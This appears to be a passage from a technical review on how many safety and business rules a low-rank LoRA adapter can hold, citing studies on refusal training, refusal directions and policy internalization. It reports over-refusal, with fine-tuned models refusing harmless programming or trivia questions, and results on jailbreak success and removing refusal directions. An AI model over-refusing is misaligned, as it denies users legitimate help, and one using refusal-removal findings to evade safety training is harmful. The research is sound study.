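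The table also assumes an update of unrestricted rank, because 1,025 independent responses need rank 1,025. In a LoRA adapter, all the rules have to share the r numbers that A computes from the key. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the overlap that results. If n vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, and n is larger than m, their squared overlaps add up to at least n(n − m)/m. For 32 vectors in eight dimensions, the total is at least 96, or at least 3 per vector on average, so the crosstalk for a typical rule is about √3, or 1.7, times its signal. This matches the ratio of 0.43 to 0.25 in the rank-8 example. The rank of a low-rank adapter is therefore a much tighter limit than the width of the model.

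Crosstalk of this kind also arises between separately trained updates. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) show that in a simplified one-layer transformer, a rank-one update that changes one fact is a scaled product of the change in the answer and the prompt's key. If someone adds two such updates together, a prompt that resembles both keys gets a mixture of both changes. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy customer who asks about a dose and an address in one message would trigger both responses. The model may be able to act on both, but the mixture is a problem if it corresponds to neither.

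### How small similarities add up to overreach

Crosstalk can also affect inputs that no rule covers. Suppose an update stores 20 orthonormal keys, and a harmless request has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each of them. How strongly the update affects that request depends heavily on whether the rules share a response.

If all 20 keys have the same response, the pushes add to 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the harmless request gets twice the push that an in-scope request gets. If the 20 responses are orthonormal, the squares of the pushes add instead, and the total is √(20 × 0.01), or about 0.45. That total consists of 20 different pushes of 0.1 each, so no single response comes close to full strength.

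The pharmacy could easily run into the shared case. Its medical rule might give the same referral for twenty kinds of question, including those about doses, interactions and symptoms. "Do you stock the 200 mg tablets?" is a little like each of them, though not much like any single one. Sharing a response saves rank, but it also lets these weak resemblances add up, so the rule overreaches and the stock question gets the referral. The same would apply to refusal training that fits in a rank-one update.

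The factor of 2 depends on all twenty similarities being positive. If their signs were random, even a shared response would typically produce a push of about 0.45. Positive similarity seems more likely for rules on related topics, and research on model editing supports this indirectly. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) examines successive edits to models that handle both images and text. The weight changes mostly pointed in similar directions, and later ones were strongly aligned. They caused harm more by accumulating in the same direction than by canceling out.

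A general formula covers both the shared and the orthonormal case. For an input x, the squared size of the total push is

Σ (x · kᵢ)(rᵢ · rⱼ)(kⱼ · x), summed over all pairs i and j

*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives nearly the same expression for the interference between edits. Interference depends on how strongly an input activates keys it shouldn't and how much the responses overlap, and reducing either one reduces it. In experiments on GPT2-XL and Llama3-8B, edits succeeded less often as interference grew, and the success rate dropped sharply once interference passed a threshold. Inputs activated far fewer wrong keys under one editing method than under another, but that method still deteriorated over a long series of edits.

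To reduce the overlap between responses, Cao and colleagues also make each new response nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones whenever interference is high. This works for an editor that can change a whole weight matrix, which has thousands of output directions. A rank-16 adapter has only 16, so it runs out of nearly orthogonal responses much sooner.

A less demanding remedy for overreach is to train on harmless requests that look like forbidden ones. In the linear model, this means adding the stock question to K with a response of zero. A column of zeros doesn't raise the rank of R, so one shared response still needs only rank one. The dot product of the detector q with the stock question must change from 2 to 0. In the example with 20 keys, this only requires the length of q to grow from about 4.5 to 5. Near-miss examples therefore need no extra rank and only a slightly longer q, as long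 as their keys are independent of the ones that should trigger the rule.

### Overlapping knowledge in real models

The frozen model already represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks, one of which arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions.

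Superposition works because most features are absent most of the time. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features that share a plane, at angles of 120 degrees. If only one is present, reading out the other two gives negative values, which ReLU replaces with zero, so the network recovers the right feature exactly. If all three are present with equal strength, they cancel to zero, and the result is indistinguishable from an empty input. For stored rules, this suggests that crosstalk does little harm when a request triggers one rule, and more when it triggers several.

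Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, asked how much such overlap matters for editing facts. (This is a different Hu from the one who proposed LoRA.) They started from a common formula for inserting one new fact with a rank-one update while disturbing the existing ones as little as possible. It uses a matrix C = KKᵀ, computed from a large sample of existing keys, which records how heavily the model uses each direction. After an edit at key kₑ, the output for another key k changes by the edit's own change multiplied by

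p(kₑ, k) = (kₑᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (kₑᵀ C⁻¹ kₑ)

The other fact is unaffected if p is 0 and receives the whole edit if p is 1. After many edits, the disturbance to that fact is the sum of these terms. The value p is a kind of similarity between keys, in which the factor C⁻¹ discounts directions that many keys share.

Hu and colleagues then measured p between 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT2-Small to Llama2-13B. They found overlaps in every layer of every model. Most values of p were close to 0, but a few were very large. In larger models, the values clustered more tightly around 0.

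The large values affected the results of editing. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. After an edit that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model also gave French as Bukovsky's native language. The value was also 1.00 between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which come from different companies. Seven pairs in that layer had a value of 1.00, and no other value was above 0.13.

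Hu and colleagues suggest that these pairs are closely related pieces of knowledge, but the subjects' names in these pairs end alike, which may be a simpler explanation. They took each key at the last token of the subject's name. GPT-J's first MLP layer runs in parallel with its first attention layer, so its key depends only on the current token, and any two names with the same last token must have identical keys there. For rules of conduct as well, a change to an early layer may respond more to a request's wording than to its content.

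In the last layers of Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, most angles between keys were close to 90 degrees after the correction for common directions. Without the correction, the keys showed no tendency to be orthogonal. The figures for random keys therefore underestimate crosstalk for simple additive storage in a real model, but they are more accurate when the update corrects for common directions.

Overlap between keys makes interference possible, but how much occurs also depends on how the developer computes the update. The pseudoinverse stores any set of linearly independent keys exactly, even if they overlap, as long as the developer solves for all of them together. Hu and colleagues use a formula that computes each edit without regard to the keys of earlier edits, so they go too far in concluding that superposition is the fundamental reason why long series of edits fail. Their measurements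 are also about facts with named subjects, and no one appears to have measured p for a set of safety rules.

### What loosens the limit

The rank limit applies to each weight matrix separately, and adapters usually change many matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so rank-one updates to one matrix in each layer can add as many as 32 independent directions across the model. Adding up the ranks gives only a rough count, however, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the layers after it. For the same reason, the editing method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which spreads each batch of new facts over several layers, has to recompute the keys as it goes.

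Nonlinearity also helps a low-rank update produce distinct responses. An MLP layer has two weight matrices separated by a nonlinear function, which passes some signals and blocks others depending on the input. A rank-one update to the first matrix always adds the same direction, but the function can turn that direction into different changes for different requests. Later layers can do the same on a larger scale. For example, a single signal for "follow the shop's policy" could lead to a referral in one conversation and an identity check in another, if the frozen model already represents which policy applies.

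Training also does better than adding up separately stored associations. Bau and colleagues describe storage by least squares, which chooses the matrix that minimizes the total squared error. It removes crosstalk completely if the keys are linearly independent, and otherwise finds the best compromise. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains a related method, the delta rule, which stores only the difference between the output the developer wants and the memory's current output. LoRA training also repeatedly corrects errors, so it should behave more like this than like simple addition. For random associations under the winner-take-all criterion, Giorlandino and colleagues put the threshold for the best possible matrix at four times that for simple addition (α of 1/2 against 1/8).

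### What tightens it

Storing different responses exactly requires more amplification when their keys are similar. If two keys have a cosine of 0.95 and need orthonormal responses, the update must amplify the difference between the keys by a factor of about 4.5. At a cosine of 0.99, the factor is 10. The update also amplifies any other input variation in the same direction. Two rules with similar triggers and opposite requirements, such as confirming a delivery date but withholding an address, may therefore be harder to store together than two rules about unrelated subjects. This problem doesn't arise when similar triggers require the same response.

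Similar keys are common in practice. *AnyEdit++* (2026) studies how to teach a model long passages by splitting them into pieces, each with its own key. In a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, neighboring fixed-length pieces often had very similar keys, so later pieces overwrote earlier ones. Splitting the passage where the next words were hard to predict made the keys closer to orthogonal. A developer has less freedom to separate the keys for rules of conduct, because customers decide how to word their requests.

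The hardest requirement is to leave the responses to all other inputs unchanged. Each protected input adds a column of zeros to R, which takes up no rank but uses up one of the matrix's independent input directions. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that the keys for a model's existing knowledge typically span the whole input space, which leaves no direction unused. An update that gave exactly zero response to all of those keys would then be zero everywhere and couldn't carry any rule. Editing methods that aim for unused directions therefore end up with rarely used ones, and each edit slightly disturbs the existing knowledge.

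## Why refusal can fit in a rank-one update

A rank-one update to some of a model's weight matrices can teach it to refuse many kinds of harmful request. A low rank can be enough for refusal because the model can give the same response to very different requests, and because many models already have some tendency to refuse. For the same reasons, success with refusal is little evidence of how many different rules such an update could carry.

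### Refusal training at rank one

Training a model to reason in a long chain of thought before it answers often makes it more likely to help with harmful requests, so developers add safety training afterwards. That tends to make the model worse at reasoning, a loss known as the safety tax. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested whether a low-rank update could avoid this loss.

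The experiments used three open models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The safety training data paired harmful requests with a one-line thought about not answering, followed by a refusal. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes through the data and LoRA ran for ten, and the models were tested after every pass. The safety tests were StrongREJECT, a set of 310 policy-violating requests, and BeaverTails, whose harmful requests span 14 categories. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe. The reasoning tests were AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (science questions), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming).

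Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but noticeably worse at reasoning. Rank-one adapters on the MLP layers made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level. The 14B model lost a little on programming and the 8B model lost a little on AIME, while the 7B model sometimes improved.

Some of the damage from full fine-tuning probably came from refusing too much rather than from lost skill. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary programming problems unless the test software started the answer for them. But they did not measure refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, so we don't know how much the rank-one adapters over-refuse. They also left out jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training.

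They then varied the adapter on the 14B model to find the minimum that would work. Each MLP layer has three matrices. The gate and up-projection matrices read the model's internal state, and the down-projection matrix writes the result back.

| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank | Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME, and close to the best on GPQA |
| Attention layers | Adapting them as well as the MLP layers made little difference |
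| Matrix within the MLP layers | The up-projection alone did as well as all three, and better on programming; the down-projection alone did clearly worse |
| Position in the model | Layers 17 to 32 of 48 did nearly as well as all layers; earlier or later blocks of 16 did worse |

The smallest successful version therefore made 16 separate rank-one changes, each to one matrix in a different layer. Each matrix has 5,120 inputs and 13,824 outputs, so the changes total about 303,000 trained numbers, or 0.002 percent of the model.

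Full fine-tuning changed far more than one direction per matrix. Any matrix is a sum of independent rank-one pieces, whose strengths are called singular values. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so a matrix with 50 equally strong pieces has a stable rank of 50. The changes made by full fine-tuning had a stable rank between about 40 and 100 in most layers. Since one direction per matrix was enough for refusal, Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the unnecessary changes harmed reasoning.

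### Where the excess rank goes

Their explanation uses linear regression. The model's existing ability and the new task are both linear maps, and they depend on perpendicular sets of input directions. Inputs for the new task also contain a little noise in the directions that the existing ability uses. Training on the new task penalizes any response to that noise, so full fine-tuning, if it runs to the end, erases the existing ability completely. (Real training stops well before that.)

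A rank-r LoRA update can change only r directions. Each one can either fit part of the new task or erase part of the existing ability. If the new task's signal is strong enough relative to the noise, fitting the task reduces the error more than erasing does, so training fits the task first. It then uses any remaining rank to erase the existing ability, starting with that ability's strongest direction.

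Let C be the error of a model that always outputs zero, and let d_new and d_old be the stable ranks of the two maps, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman call their intrinsic dimensions. If r_new is the exact rank of the new task, they prove that

error on the new task ≥ C(1 − r/d_new)

error on the existing ability ≤ C(r − r_new)/d_old

The second bound applies when r is at least r_new, and it omits a term that is negligible when the noise is weak. A rank-1 update to learn a task of dimension 4 leaves at least 75 percent of the error. A rank-5 update for a task of rank 1 has an excess of 4, which degrades an existing ability of dimension 118.5 by at most about 3 percent of C, and one of dimension 15.5 by up to 26 percent. In simulations, a wide range of ranks worked well when the existing ability had dimension 118.5, but only a narrow range did when it had dimension 15.5. When it had dimension 1.2,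 no rank worked for both the new task and the existing one.

LoRA should therefore do best when the new task is simple and the existing ability it must preserve is complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think refusal and reasoning fit that description, but they did not measure the dimension of either. To test the idea, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model without reasoning training, to refuse harmful requests. They expected instruction following to have a lower dimension than reasoning. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness, as the theory predicts. But this model was also about a fifth the size of the smallest reasoning model, which might explain the failure just as well.

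### Whether safety has directions of its own

LoRA has worked on larger instruction-tuned models. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained four of them on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. The table gives the percentage of attacks in the WildJailbreak test that succeeded, followed by MMLU accuracy.

| Model | Attacks: original | Attacks: LoRA | Attacks: full | MMLU: original | MMLU: LoRA | MMLU: full |
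|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 9.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 56.8 | 53.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.6 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 45.2 |

Full fine-tuning stopped nearly every attack, but the models then scored only 9 and 6 percent on MMLU. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything could still score 25 percent by guessing. The lower scores suggest that the models were declining to answer, and Mou and colleagues did find that they often refused harmless requests. LoRA stopped somewhat fewer attacks but did far less damage.

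These results suggest that LoRA doesn't need a reasoning model to work well, and they make model size a more likely reason for the failure at 1.5 billion parameters. But they don't support rank one as a general rule. Mou and colleagues found that very small ranks damaged general ability slightly more, and that rank 16 worked best on the 14B model. Their jailbreak prompts use 15 kinds of attack, and recognizing these may take more directions than recognizing plain harmful requests.

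Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to orthogonality. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original matrix. The largest cosine between them was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety into a nearly separate subspace, where it does not disturb other abilities. Consistent with this account, LoRA changed the model's internal states less than full fine-tuning on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreaks. Adapters trained on finance or programming data also fit the account, since they overlapped more with the original model and did more harm.

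The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only eight of the roughly 4,096 directions in such a matrix. If the original matrix has full rank, no update can be orthogonal to all of its input directions. Chance alone would also produce a low overlap. If the update's directions were random, the largest of the roughly 14,000 cosines compared across all of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices would be around 0.06. The LoRA updates therefore overlapped with the model's strongest directions about as little as random updates would have. The more notable result is that full fine-tuning used those directions heavily.

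Xue and Mirzasoleiman looked for the same effect using measures of the whole update. In most layers, LoRA's update overlapped less with the original weights than full fine-tuning's did, but sometimes only slightly. They also removed the part of a rank-4 update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original matrix. This made the model less safe until they scaled up the remainder. The balance between safety and performance then improved a little on three of the four reasoning tests and got slightly worse on HumanEval. Enforcing orthogonality should have helped more if it were the main reason for LoRA's success.

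*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) rejects the idea of a separate safety subspace. In its experiments, the directions with a strong effect on behavior increased both usefulness and harmfulness, and harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions. These results are compatible with the numbers from Mou and colleagues, because an update can miss a matrix's eight strongest directions and still change others that ordinary abilities depend on. There is good evidence that LoRA refusal training does little damage, but the explanation for this is not well supported, so a developer can't assume that a second or third safety update would also do little damage.

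### One refusal direction or several

The usual explanation for the success of rank one is a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues. They computed a single direction by averaging a model's internal states over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Removing this direction from the internal states made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A rank-one update could learn to add this direction whenever a request is harmful.

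That account doesn't explain why the down-projection did worst, since it is the MLP matrix that writes directly to the model's internal state. The up-projection reads from that state, so the update may work mainly by detecting harm and leaving later parts of the model to produce the refusal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports that attention layers provide most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless content. An MLP matrix in the middle of the model could read that signal from earlier attention layers, though nobody has checked this for rank-one safety updates.

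Later work has found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used training to find directions that control refusal, instead of taking the difference between averages. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions for which every mixture with positive weights also controlled refusal. But perpendicular directions weren't always independent. Because the network is not linear, removing one could weaken another in later layers.

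Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that can each be removed without changing the strength of the others anywhere in the model. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions made attacks succeed more often, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original single direction. This is good evidence that refusal has several mechanisms, but each affects refusal of harmful requests in general, so they look more like backups for one rule than like separate rules. All the searches used the same target responses, which may have hidden more specialized mechanisms. Having backups also makes refusal easier to add than to remove, because a safety update needs only one working mechanism.

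*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect. At the chosen strength, Gemma-2-9B refused at least 92 percent of both harmful and harmless requests with every direction. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of refusal, such as whether the model warned about harm or reminded the user that it is not human.

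Removing directions gave different results. On Gemma, removing the direction for any one category stopped at most 14 percent of refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81 percent. On Qwen-7B-Chat, three of the single-category directions also stopped about half or more. A simple model explains most of the gap. Suppose each direction combines a shared part with a category-specific part, and the category-specific parts are perpendicular to one another. If the directions have cosines of 0.5, removing one of them leaves half of the shared signal. Averaging all 11 nearly cancels the category-specific parts, so removing the average leaves only about 8 percent of the shared signal. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure when they broke the internal states into smaller features, with a core common to all categories and a long tail of features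 for particular topics or styles.

Some kinds of refusal have less in common. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's hidden instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for the two were about 75 degrees apart. Switching off 250 features linked to harm cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent and left refusals to reveal the instructions at 100 percent. Switching off 250 features linked to questions about the model itself cut refusals to reveal the instructions to 35 percent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 percent. They used at most 20 prompts per category, and most of the lost refusals to reveal the instructions became evasive answers rather than disclosures. Even so, this is the clearest sign that one model can hold two refusal rules that work partly separately.

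The trigger for refusal also differs between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal depended on signs of harm in two and on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear. Refusal might therefore fit in a rank-one update on one family of models but need more directions on another.

These findings are consistent if refusal is largely one response with many triggers. The evidence for a single direction comes mostly from the response, while the triggers and the wording provide most of the evidence for several directions. The response matters more for a low-rank update because extra triggers don't require extra rank.

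### Whether fourteen harm categories are fourteen constraints

Rank-one adapters made models safe on all 14 categories in BeaverTails, but this does not necessarily mean that one rank can carry 14 constraints. Some of the categories do describe separate rules. For example, a service for novelists could allow violent scenes and still forbid leaks of personal data.

Nobody has shown that the adapter treats the 14 categories of harmful request separately. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the same response to every harmful request and never allowed one category while forbidding the rest, so a single rule, "refuse harmful requests", explains their results as well as 14 rules would. Their theory also supports the single rule. If the categories needed 14 independent and equally strong responses, the new task would have dimension 14, and a rank-one update would leave at least 93 percent of the error.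 That figure applies to a single linear map, and a real model has many nonlinear layers, but it makes 14 unrelated responses unlikely to explain why rank one succeeds.

Rank would not prevent a developer from removing one category, as long as they all share a response. If q₁ to q₁₄ detect the categories and r is the shared refusal, the complete update is

r(q₁ + q₂ + … + q₁₄)ᵀ

This update has rank one, and subtracting rq₅ᵀ would switch off only the fifth category. But ordinary training produces just the sum, so the developer can't tell which part of it is q₅.

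Refusal categories can be separable if the training data labels them. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3 8B to begin each refusal with a special token for one of five categories. Blocking one token reduced refusals in its category and had little effect on the others. The exception was requests that treat the model as human, many of which also fit another category. They did not test how small an update could achieve this.

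Without such labels, training a model to refuse some questions tends to make it refuse others too. When Jain and colleagues added 2,000 refusals of questions about recent or unclear dates to a model's training data, the model also began to refuse about 15 percent of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of similar but answerable questions prevented this. Unlabeled refusal training thus seems to strengthen a general tendency to refuse, which is easy to fit into a rank-one update but hard to separate into narrower tendencies afterwards.

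A direct test would be to train a rank-one adapter to refuse requests in 13 categories and answer those in the fourteenth, then repeat this with each category as the exception. A harder version would give every category its own response. This is closer to what the pharmacy needs, because an adapter that had learned only to refuse would never refer a customer to a pharmacist.

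## Many distinct rules trained together

The refusal experiments trained one response to many kinds of request. A developer with twenty rules usually needs several responses, each tied to its own situations, and would like to train them all at once. In the two closest experiments, researchers taught a model eight safety policies in one and up to 242 small business rules in the other. Neither experiment shows how many rules fit at a given rank, because the first kept both the rank and the number of policies fixed, and the researchers in the second do not say whether their update was low-rank.

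### One adapter for eight policies

Pathmanathan and Huang wanted to serve users who need different sets of safety policies. Eight policies that can each be on or off give 2⁸ = 256 possible sets, which is too many to train a separate model for each. Their system, Compliance2LoRA (July 2026), generates the adapter with a second network, called a hypernetwork, in four steps:

1. A frozen embedding model turns the written description of each policy into a vector.
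2. Trainable attention layers combine these vectors into one. To switch a policy off, the operator masks its vector so that the attention layers ignore it.
3. A small network turns the combined vector into A and B matrices of rank 32, one pair for each attention and MLP matrix in a layer.
4. The system adds the same A and B matrices to every layer of a frozen reasoning model.

Ordinary LoRA gives each layer its own matrices. Sharing one set across the 28 layers of the 7B model cuts the adapter from about 81 million parameters to about 2.9 million. But training also updates the hypernetwork, so the adapter doesn't hold all the learned information about the policies.

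The reasoning model writes the training data, which consist of four responses to each harmful request: one with all the policies in its prompt, one with all except the policy most relevant to the request, one with only that policy, and one with none. Training leaves the policies out of the prompt, so only the generated adapter carries information about which ones are on. The first stage trains the system to reproduce each response under the matching mask. The second uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one response over another.

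| Policies switched on | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| All | Written with all policies | Written without the relevant one |
| All but the relevant one | Written without the relevant one | Written with all policies |
| Only the relevant one | Written with only that policy | Written with no policies |
| None | Written with no policies | Written with only that policy |

Every response in the table is right under one mask and wrong under another, so the system can't do well on these pairs just by making the model generally more cautious.

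Pathmanathan and Huang tested two sizes of DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen on harmful requests kept out of training. They evaluated the responses with Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content. One of the comparison methods, deliberative alignment, trains a model on reasoning that cites the policies, so the policies no longer have to be in the prompt.

| Method | Safe responses, 1.5B model | Safe responses, 7B model |
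|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Policies in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Deliberative alignment | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Compliance2LoRA, all policies on | 90.1% | 97.6% |

The adapter leads deliberative alignment by only 0.6 points on the 7B model, so the two are best treated as equal. That is still a good result for a rank-32 adapter that repeats the same matrices in every layer. The adapter also used fewer tokens than putting the policies in the prompt, averaging 577 per request instead of 2,082.

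The safety rate is weak evidence that the adapter holds eight different responses, because Llama Guard only classified responses as safe or unsafe. The self-harm policy requires sympathy and a helpline, the copyright policy suggests offering a summary, and the hate-speech policy allows factual answers to academic questions, but a model that flatly refused every request would still get a perfect score. The other measure, how often the model's reasoning mentions a policy, wouldn't detect excessive refusal either.

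### Switching policies off

Masking gives better evidence of whether the policies are separate. After the first training stage alone, switching off a policy didn't return either model to its original behavior. The 7B model still gave safe responses to 90.9 percent of requests in that policy's category, compared with 80.0 percent for the original model. For the 1.5B model, the figures were 83.9 and 70.8 percent.

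This is partly by design. With one policy off, the model learns to imitate responses written with the other seven policies in the prompt, and some of those may cover the same request. For example, a request for help stalking someone falls under both the privacy and criminal behavior policies. Training may also have strengthened the general tendency to refuse that made rank-one safety updates possible.

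Like the policy on physical violence, the policy on sexual content did not fully switch off. The model reasoned less about it, but responses on the main test set stayed safe. Pathmanathan and Huang again attribute this to the original model's refusal training.

They also tested whether an operator could switch off two policies at once, using pairs for which the training data had no dedicated examples. A GPT model counted how many responses explicitly reasoned about each of three policies. These are the counts for the 7B model:

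| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 172 | 97 |
| Misinformation and privacy | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 75 | 183 | 62 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 359 | 79 | 66 |

The masks partly worked on the new pairs. Reasoning about misinformation fell by about three quarters, reasoning about privacy by about half, and reasoning about sexual content by about a third.

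Reasoning about the policy left on should not have changed. Switching off either of the first two pairs hardly affected it, but switching off privacy and sexual content increased reasoning about misinformation by 35 percent. On the 1.5B model, the same switch reduced it by 20 percent. Other methods had similar side effects. Removing the same pairs of policies from the 7B model's prompt changed reasoning about the remaining policy by up to 37 percent, and models trained separately for each set differed by 32 to 48 percent.

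These counts cover what the model wrote while reasoning, but a model can mention a privacy policy and still reveal the address. The experiment shows that one system can learn partly separate controls for several policies, but it does not measure how reliably the system follows all eight at once.

### Business rules trained into the weights

Companies that use language models as customer-service agents usually put their policy documents in the prompt, and these can run to about 50,000 tokens. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how to train the rules into the model instead, which they call internalization. They built a generator that writes artificial policy documents of controlled difficulty. In a typical request, the agent must look up a customer's records, calculate several values according to the policy, and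 pass them to the right software tool. The request counts as a success only if every action is correct.

The generator can vary four kinds of complexity: the number of databases, the number of tasks, the depth of the rules and the demands of the user's request. The number of databases made little difference in early tests, and the researchers left users' requests to vary at random. The main experiments therefore varied the other two:

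- **Tasks.** A document at level N defines N tasks, each with N values to calculate. Levels 3, 5, 8 and 12 therefore have 9, 25, 64 and 144 values, each with its own rule.
- **Depth.** This is the number of nested if-then conditions behind each value. A baggage allowance that depends on the customer's membership tier and then on the cabin class has a depth of two.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples. A short identifier replaced the policy document in the prompt. The table gives the success rate of Qwen2.5-32B on documents with five tasks.

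| Depth | 1,000 examples | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 80% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| 2 | 3% | 23% | 31% | 47% | 59% |
| 3 | 0% | 14% | 26% | 32% | 52% |

All three documents have rules for 25 values, but they were not equally hard to learn. The model learned the shallow rules almost perfectly but got nearly half the requests wrong with the deepest ones. Deeper rules have more branches, so a fixed number of examples covers each branch less often. At depth 3, the success rate was still rising quickly at 30,000 examples, which suggests that the model needed more examples rather than more capacity.

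A second training method supports that reading. Liu and colleagues had a language model sort the policy statements into facts, required behaviors, simple conditions and complex conditions, then write practice material for each type. It wrote the most for complex conditions, with 5,000 simulated cases each. The model was trained on this material before the 30,000 worked examples. Its success rate reached 99, 90 and 85 percent at depths 1, 2 and 3. The extra material could amount to 125,000 cases for one document, so most of the improvement may come from more practice.

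The pharmacy's refund rule could be harder to train than its medical rule if refunds have exceptions for damaged goods, prescription items and loyalty members. A developer would have to generate examples for each combination of exceptions, so this one rule could need more data than several simple ones.

### More rules or more chances to fail

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on four policy documents at once, mixing their training data. Together the documents had rules for 242 values, all at depth 1. The table compares the success rates with those from training on each document alone, using the second method and 30,000 worked examples.

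| Tasks in the document | Values to calculate | Trained alone | Trained with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 25 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 64 | 76% | 78% |
| 12 | 144 | 70% | 72% |

The documents did not measurably interfere with one another. Each result comes from a single run, so the two-point gains mean little. The identifier in the prompt probably helped by indicating which document applied. Pharmacy customers don't label their questions "medical" or "refund", so a model trained on the pharmacy's rules would also have to identify which rule applies to a message.

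Success falls from 86 to 70 percent as the documents get longer, but the larger number of values per task can explain this without the rules weakening one another. A task in the shortest document has three values to get right, while a task in the longest has twelve. If each request involves one task and errors are independent, the model gets each value right 95.1 percent of the time with the shortest document and 97.1 percent with the longest. Under these assumptions, accuracy per value did not fall, even though the longest document had 16 times as many rules.

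The same calculation for Qwen2.5-32B gives a slight decline, from 99.7 to 99.2 percent per value. In both models, the number of values each request needs can explain most of the drop in success. This is an inference from the totals, and it would be wrong if most failures came from a single mistake, such as opening the wrong customer's record.

Liu and colleagues don't say whether they trained an adapter or all the weights, and their training software, LlamaFactory, supports both. Their results show that a 32-billion-parameter model can learn a few hundred simple rules together without obvious interference, but not that a rank-16 adapter could hold those rules.

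### Following, reciting and replacing a trained rule

Liu and colleagues also used the policy documents to compare following rules with knowing what they say. For five tasks at depth 3, they asked Qwen3-32B questions about the policy it had learned, and another model graded the answers. As they raised the number of worked examples from 1,000 to 30,000, success on the tasks rose from 16 to 47 percent, but the score on questions about the policy fell from 59 to 13 out of 100. The untrained model scored 76 when given the document.

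A model can therefore get better at applying a set of rules while losing the ability to state them. Liu and colleagues suspect that the worked examples taught the model fixed solutions to the tasks. Whatever the reason, a developer can't check which rules an update carries by asking the model to list them.

Trained rules were also hard to change from the prompt. When the prompt included a change to part of the policy, the model trained with both methods completed 25 percent of requests correctly, and the model trained only on worked examples completed none. A model with no special training completed 53 percent when the full policy was in the prompt. If the pharmacy shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, a line in the prompt may not override the old limit, and the developer may have to retrain the update.

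General instruction following held up much better. On IFEval, a standard test of whether models meet requirements such as a minimum length, the trained models scored between 42 and 47 percent, compared with 44 percent before training.

### The missing test of rules against rank

No published experiment appears to train a growing number of safety rules into an adapter of fixed rank and then test every rule. The closest experiments vary the number of facts. In Back and colleagues' phone-number experiments, recall dropped suddenly at a number of facts that depended on the rank. That number can't be converted into a number of rules because, unlike a fact, a rule requires the model to recognize when it applies and to leave similar cases alone when it doesn't.

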